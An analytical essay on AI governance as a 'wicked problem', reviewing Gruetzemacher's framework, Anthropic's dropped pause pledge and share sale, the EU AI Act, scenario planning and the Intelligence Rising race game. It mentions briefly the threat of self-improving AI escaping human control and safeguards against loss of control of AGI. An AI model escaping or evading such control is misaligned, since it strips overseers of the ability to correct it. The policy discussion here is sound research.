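Gruetzemacher argued that people who want to end the AGI problem also cause it, because part of what everyone spends helps companies make money from AI. This resembles the climate case, where a campaigner still has to heat a house, but the connection is weak. Most people who buy a phone aren't trying to prevent dangerous AGI, and a worried person can avoid AI products more easily than heating. Purchases are also only one source of the money, and investors choose to provide some of the rest. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

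The entries for the other two problems have different faults. For jobs, Gruetzemacher wrote that regulation would only hurt a country's economy. That explains why governments hold back, but it does not show that people who want to prevent job losses are causing them. A better example would be an office worker who fears losing her job to AI but uses it to finish her reports faster.

For weapons, the entry describes states that want limits eventually but want to finish developing the technology first, which fits the feature well in principle. But Chesterman finds that the more able governments are to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding limits. The countries trying to end the problem are therefore mostly not the ones causing it, and the dispute looks more like an ordinary one between opposing sides.

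A much stronger example for AGI is a company that warns about the danger while building the technology. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made this charge against Anthropic the day before the share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* points out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges. The statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a rare coalition.

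The coalition is broad partly because its members object to different things. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, as one of the signers. He is unlikely to share the worries of another signer, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic, but not agreement about AGI.

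Anthropic has argued since *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that this access requires an organisation able to build such models and willing to put safety first. The company also describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave frontier development to others.

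The disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If its rivals would have built equally capable models at the same time, the company adds little to the danger and may reduce it through its research and the example it sets. If its products and fundraising have pushed rivals to move faster, it has helped create the situation it uses to justify itself. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up cannot settle this, because it covers progress inside the company and not the company's effect on its rivals.

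Under either answer, though, Anthropic fits the feature better than a buyer of AI products does, because it builds advanced AI while working to prevent a catastrophe from it. Unlike the person heating a house, Anthropic could stop, but it believes that stopping would not end the race.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also contains a good example of entanglement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers go faster. If that reasoning is correct, the redactions slow the race a little, but they also make it harder for governments and the public to judge how close the danger is. Ackoff warned about this kind of conflict, which Gruetzemacher's own examples lacked.

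### Discounting and the pause pledge

Gruetzemacher called the last feature hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, the present value *V* of a reward is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* is how steeply the person discounts. Take *k* = 1 per year and a choice between 60 now and 100 in a year. The 100 is worth 100/2 = 50 today, so the person takes the 60. Now move both rewards five years further away. The 60 is worth 60/6 = 10, and the 100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger reward. The plan lasts until six months before the smaller reward is due, when the two values are equal, and after that the person gives in.

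Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. Someone who halves the value of a reward for every year of delay would also take 60 now over 100 in a year. If both rewards are delayed by five more years, their values are about 1.9 and 1.6, so this person still prefers the smaller reward and never breaks a plan.

None of Gruetzemacher's three entries describes a reversal. He predicted that people would not delay useful AI for the sake of longer-term benefits, but a consistently impatient person would not delay it either. His entry on jobs is similar. His entry on weapons barely concerns discounting, because he wrote that policymakers seek long-term as well as short-term strategic benefits. Planning for an advantage in twenty years takes the future into account, even if the plan is selfish or mistaken.

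Levin and colleagues compared governments to smokers who break their plans, but they used the word "irrational" for the failure of whole societies to act on overwhelming evidence of the risk. One possible test for AI is whether decision makers are ignoring evidence that strong. Another is whether they abandon commitments when the time comes to keep them.

AI does poorly on the first test because the evidence is not overwhelming. Chesterman contrasts climate change, where scientists broadly agree about the problem, with AI, where there is no consensus. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw. A minister who reads METR and then Naam could reasonably be unsure how urgent the problem is.

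Uncertainty is not a good reason to do nothing if the loss could be permanent. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: early action on a technology is easy but poorly informed, while waiting brings knowledge but makes action harder. A government that waits for proof about AGI may get it too late to act. Waiting would be a mistake about risk, which is different from ignoring a known danger.

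Anthropic's pause commitment is a useful case for the second test. In 2023 the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. At first sight, it behaved like the smoker, making a promise when the sacrifice was distant and withdrawing it as the sacrifice drew near.

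Anthropic's stated reason was different. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A company that didn't discount the future at all could reason this way, because the argument depends on what rivals will do, not on when the consequences occur.

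The sequence of events fits both explanations. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that they might not stop, which counts against its account. But it may have expected governments or competitors to adopt similar rules, and changed its mind when they did not. A better test would be whether the company accepts a pause that also binds its competitors. If it refused one that met its safety concerns, competition with rivals would no longer account for the refusal, and discounting would become a more likely explanation.

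If Anthropic's reason is sincere, its decision is mainly evidence that AI lacks a central authority, because no one could hold its rivals to the same promise. It would be a mistake to count the decision as evidence of irrational discounting too. The smoker's arrangement works because a friend holds the cigarettes, but Anthropic's original pledge left the company with the power to rewrite its own policy.

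## Planning methods: dialogue maps, lasting policies and scenarios

In 2018, Gruetzemacher advised people working on AI policy to map their disagreements in public, watch how early choices limit later ones, and save their effort for the most entangled problems. He did not recommend scenario planning (preparing for several plausible futures instead of one forecast). His papers on scenario planning date from 2019 onwards.

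### Mapping a disagreement

Writers on wicked problems in organisations often recommend organised, deliberate communication. Camillus, for example, advised companies to involve more stakeholders, write down their opinions and hold retreats. Jeff Conklin, whose 2006 book Gruetzemacher relied on, blamed much of the difficulty of wicked problems on fragmentation among the people involved. His remedy is dialogue mapping, in which a group's questions, answers and arguments go into a shared diagram as people talk. A simple invented map might grow like this:

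1. The group writes down a question: must developers show a government their safety tests before releasing a model?
2. Members attach rival answers: "yes, for every model" and "only for the most capable models".
3. They attach arguments to each answer. Checking every model might catch dangers that nobody expected, but it might also swamp a small agency.

The last argument raises a new question about how many models the agency can check in a year, which somebody can answer with research. If the group also disagrees about how much delay to accept for safety, facts won't settle the matter. The map at least shows which kind of disagreement people are having.

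Gruetzemacher wanted a digital platform for dialogue mapping that would be open to all stakeholders, by which he meant all of humanity. He suggested that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the large AI companies, or an intergovernmental agency like the UN's climate panel could maintain it. He also thought the method would help inside organisations that work on AI policy.

The smaller use is easier to defend. A dozen people in a room can agree that two of their questions are the same, but a platform with a million contributors needs editors to merge duplicates and decide what goes at the top. Those editors would have considerable power, because how people formulate a wicked problem helps determine the remedy they choose. Gruetzemacher did not explain who would appoint them.

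Secrecy is another obstacle. Gruetzemacher cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conclusion that openness about risk analysis and methods of controlling AI is clearly good, provided other sensitive information is left out. That exception can cover a lot, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. A public map would also be least reliable on military AI, where governments have strong reasons to hide their work.

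In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) proposed a narrower kind of platform, a wiki describing every known design for human-level AI. They also suggested running the Delphi technique online. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. These tools would gather technical knowledge but do little to help a public that disagrees about what AI should be for.

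### Good enough answers

Gruetzemacher took his advice on saving effort from Ackoff, who distinguished three ways to deal successfully with a problem. People solve a problem when they find the best answer, resolve it when they find one that is good enough, and dissolve it when they change the situation so that the choice no longer matters. An engineer could solve a small part of a city's congestion by finding the traffic-light timings that minimise waiting. The city could resolve the congestion with a toll that keeps delays tolerable, even if a different toll would work slightly better. It could dissolve the problem by allowing so much housing near the offices that few people needed to drive to work, which would make the choice of toll unimportant.

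Some AI problems affect the wider outcome more than others, so Gruetzemacher advised planners to accept good-enough answers where they can and use the resources they save on other problems. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which problems are the most entangled, and Gruetzemacher probably misjudged this when he ranked accountability lowest.

The advice is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. Levin and colleagues list "satisficing", or settling for a good enough answer, among the planning models that Rittel and Webber challenged in their essay. One difficulty is that people need a shared standard to judge whether an answer is good enough, and they often lack one in a wicked problem.

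A policy must be much more reliable if its failure would cause a permanent loss. If a safeguard against losing control of AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A city can tolerate that risk with a toll, because it can replace a failed toll the next year.

### Flynn's advice to newcomers

Gruetzemacher also disagreed with Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher, about who should do the work. In a 2017 post on careers, Flynn argued that the field was short of "disentanglement research", which turns confused, connected questions into ones people can study separately. Until more of this research was done, he advised most newcomers to build up skills and career experience instead of contributing directly.

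Gruetzemacher agreed that the entangled questions were holding the field back, but he thought Flynn's advice could be dangerous. It might exclude people with useful views, while those who ignored it would keep working without guidance or proper peer review. He feared that poor work could then lead to policies that were hard to change.

That last step is the least convincing, because a bad paper does no lasting harm to policy unless someone with power adopts it. Flynn's advice also had a practical advantage, since experienced researchers have limited time to supervise beginners. But waiting does more harm when time is running out, and the people who wait may miss the period when their work could have mattered. Flynn's post now has a notice saying he no longer endorses it.

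### Policies that gain support

Gruetzemacher's paper describes applied forward reasoning, the method Levin and colleagues devised for super wicked problems, but does not use it to work through an AI policy. The method starts from path dependence, the way earlier choices narrow or steer later ones. Scholars usually study path dependence in retrospect, asking, for example, why typists still use the QWERTY keyboard when a more efficient layout exists. Levin and colleagues ask how a policy adopted now could start a path-dependent process.

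They distrust large reforms that require everyone to change at once. Such a reform usually fails to win enough support, and if it does pass, the shock can make people resist it or the next government may repeal it. A modest policy can achieve more if it grows. They suggest three questions for finding one:

- What would make the policy hard to reverse immediately?
- What would strengthen support among the people it already covers?
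- What would bring more people under it?

A policy can survive without a good answer about immediate reversal, provided that support builds quickly. Levin and colleagues treat growing support and wider coverage as essential. They identify four processes that can produce these effects, and their best-documented case is private health insurance in the United States:

| Process | How it works | What happened in American health insurance |
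|---|---|---|
| **Lock-in** | The policy is hard to remove from the start | The government gave prepaid hospital plans a tax exemption in the 1930s, and removing it would have taken away a popular benefit |
| **Self-reinforcement** | Reversal becomes more costly over time | Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run a complicated private system |
| **Increasing returns** | The benefits grow over time | Colleges trained accountants and other staff for the system, which lowered insurers' costs |
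| **Positive feedback** | Newcomers join and strengthen the position of those already inside | Workers without cover saw its benefits and sought it too, which enlarged the coalition behind private insurance |

Membership of the Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945. Each increase made it harder to introduce health care for everyone.

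Military spending had a similar effect on nuclear power. The US Navy's contracts favoured reactors cooled with ordinary "light" water, so this technology was well ahead of its rivals when demand for civilian nuclear power arrived. By the mid-1980s, light-water reactors made up more than 80 per cent of American nuclear capacity. This example may be more relevant to AI, because it shows how a government can steer a technology through its purchases as well as through regulation.

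These histories show that small decisions can have large effects, but not that planners can produce such effects on purpose. No one in the 1930s set out to block universal health care with a tax exemption. Levin and colleagues see no reason why the processes must remain accidental, which is fair, but their examples are decisions that scholars noticed because the effects grew. Many other small policies presumably disappeared, and a planner would need to know how often that happens.

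### The EU AI Act as an illustration

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, can show how the three questions might work for AI, although neither Gruetzemacher nor Levin and colleagues applied them to the Act.

The Act is fairly hard to repeal, because the European Commission would have to propose repeal and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states would have to agree. But Levin and colleagues point out that a policy's details are easier to change than its goals. Officials can lower a speed limit from 60 to 55 miles an hour much more easily than they can abandon the aim of reducing road deaths. The Act's timetable is one such detail, and changing it can weaken the law considerably without repealing any of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, by up to 16 months.

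Support for the Act could grow as companies invest in compliance. A firm that has hired auditors and rebuilt its testing to comply would have wasted that money if the law disappeared, much as American hospitals would have wasted money if private insurance had ended. Postponement weakens this effect because a firm that prepared early has spent money on something its slower rivals did not yet need, so it may also wait next time.

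The Act can also have effects outside Europe. Once foreign developers have paid to comply, some may want governments elsewhere to impose the same costs on their competitors. Levin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in environmental policy, where businesses and campaigners support the same rule for different reasons. But developers could also sell a separate version in Europe, or lobby together against the law. Carbon taxes have often met organised opposition because a few industries bear much of the cost while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, and AI rules divide costs and benefits in the same way.

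On this reading, the Act has a reasonable chance of lasting but is less likely to spread. It may also grow too slowly. Levin and colleagues say that planners must judge whether a policy can grow before time runs out. A provision in the American Endangered Species Act of 1973 did not change forest management in the Pacific Northwest until the 1990s, while the AI abilities that METR measures have been doubling every few months.

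### Locking in a mistake

A policy that is hard for opponents to reverse is also hard for its supporters to correct. This objection is serious because two of Levin and colleagues' main examples, the keyboard and American health insurance, involve arrangements that lasted even though many people thought there was a better one. Levin and colleagues warn against locking in low standards and against giving the first beneficiaries a reason to keep others out.

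One answer is to make the basic duty lasting but keep its details adjustable. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, so the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. California's air regulator took a similar precaution shortly before adopting the state's carbon market, when it published a draft plan for dealing with any unexpected harm from the rules.

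Adjustable settings carry a risk, because a company that cannot get the law repealed can lobby for a weaker threshold. Lawmakers could make the rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen, but then a rule that was too strict would be hard to fix. The choice depends on whether a rule that is too strict would do more harm than one that is too lax. For a rule about software that sorts job applicants, the harms may be roughly equal. For a rule meant to stop developers from losing control of AGI, one that is too strict would delay useful products, while one that is too lax might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

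### Why Gruetzemacher turned to scenarios

Applied forward reasoning is related to scenario planning. Levin and colleagues drew on earlier researchers who had built scenarios by reasoning forward from uncertain events, but wanted to design policies that steer towards a chosen future. Scenario planners usually ask how an organisation would cope with several possible futures, including ones it cannot control. In the best-known success, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell used the method before the 1973 oil crisis and came through it better than its competitors.

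Gruetzemacher's argument about entanglement is a reason to use scenarios for AI. When AGI arrives may depend on whether governments restrict its development, which may depend on how many voters have lost their jobs to earlier systems. A forecast that gives only a date leaves out these connections. A revised version of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Gruetzemacher wrote with Jess Whittlestone, cites the problems' entanglement as the reason for combining several methods of studying the future.

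*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey, cites the 2018 paper for the idea that AI progress and the social changes it causes could affect later progress in complex ways. The survey therefore asked experts about five scenarios of increasingly transformative AI. The experts expected the less extreme scenarios sooner and were less uncertain about them.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice also wanted to map the routes to human-level AI. A 2009 workshop of 13 experts had tried to draw up a single roadmap and failed, partly because participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research. The organisers compared the task to climbing a mountain with many paths, where nobody can tell which is easiest. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed "scenario mapping", which shows possible developments as points in a network, with arrows from each to those it could lead to. One version typically has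 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional scenario planning. Gruetzemacher's dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, developed and demonstrated two techniques of this kind, and the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) invited other researchers to try variations.

This work follows only part of the 2018 argument, which included unemployment, elections and spying among its entangled problems. The proposed map of routes to human-level AI shows how one technical advance could lead to another. A game that Gruetzemacher helped develop comes closer to covering those problems.

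### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to build very advanced AI. It usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then reveals what happened, using dice for uncertain outcomes such as the result of a cyberattack or the safety of a finished AI system.

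In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The evidence is mainly what three facilitators remembered. They had filled in a record form for only 17 games. Before the study, each facilitator received the forms for his own games as a reminder, from a researcher who had not run any. Each then listed his observations separately, and the three grouped them together.

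They reported that no team had ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI risk, and those playing companies often talked to the governments about safety. Earlier pauses were more successful. Players who stopped before reaching AGI and used the time to check that their systems were safe often avoided a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic.

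This resembles the smoker who can make a sensible plan but can't keep it a few days later. It suggests that a pause is easier to arrange before anyone is close to winning. But the rules of the game could also explain this. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would finish without it. Real developers have no final turn, so they could gain more from waiting. The finding about earlier pauses may also reflect how the game was run, because the facilitators helped decide how safe a system was and may have rewarded the caution they already believed in.

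Agreements between governments were also fragile. Governments agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and in those games at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players mostly gave little thought to path dependence, the way their early policies would shape later choices about AGI. They also tended to react to the last problem. Some government players were still working on misinformation when companies had moved on to automating jobs on a large scale.

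The designers had built some of this into the game. They made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly to surprise the players, and arranged for companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early. The governments' slowness in the game is therefore weak evidence of how real governments would act. The designers later found, to their dismay, that the game's pace was closer to reality than what they had expected.

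A larger limitation, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, is that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study. They also exchanged lessons over the years, so their recollections are not independent. They recruited groups of players by word of mouth, so many came from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Almost half the games were in Britain, and none of the listed locations was in China. The study's description of China as fairly consistent and careful about safety therefore mostly reflects how Europeans and Americans imagine the Chinese government.

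The game is better for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. A government that had never considered an attack by the losing side could learn from seeing one in a single game, but it could not calculate the chance of a war from 43 games. Teams that did not help design the game could run similar exercises in other countries, as the facilitators recommend, and record the results as they go.

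### What scenarios can add to forecasts

Advocates of scenario planning treat it as a complement to forecasting. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *scenario planning for ai x risk*, recommends using scenarios to compare strategies for avoiding a catastrophe and to decide which questions are worth forecasting. For example, a planner might find that a proposed treaty works in every scenario except one in which small groups can train dangerous models cheaply, and would then forecast the cost of training.

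Detailed scenarios can also mislead people about probability. *musings on scenario forecasting and ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes that people often hear one story of an AI disaster, find a step they could prevent, and dismiss the danger. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 33 per cent chance of happening. Someone who doubts the story may be right, but many other routes may lead to the same disaster. A vivid story can also cause the opposite mistake, by making one route seem more likely than it is.

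*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) describes the forecasting field as immature. It separates three stages that a single date for AGI combines: when a system gains a capability, when people use it, and when society changes as a result. The distinction matters for Gruetzemacher's three problems because an army might deploy a new capability within months while employers take years. It also discusses forecasting intermediate milestones, which planners could use to check their scenarios. If a scenario has AI agents running whole research projects by a certain year and they cannot do so by then, planners can revise the scenario before a government bases policy on it.
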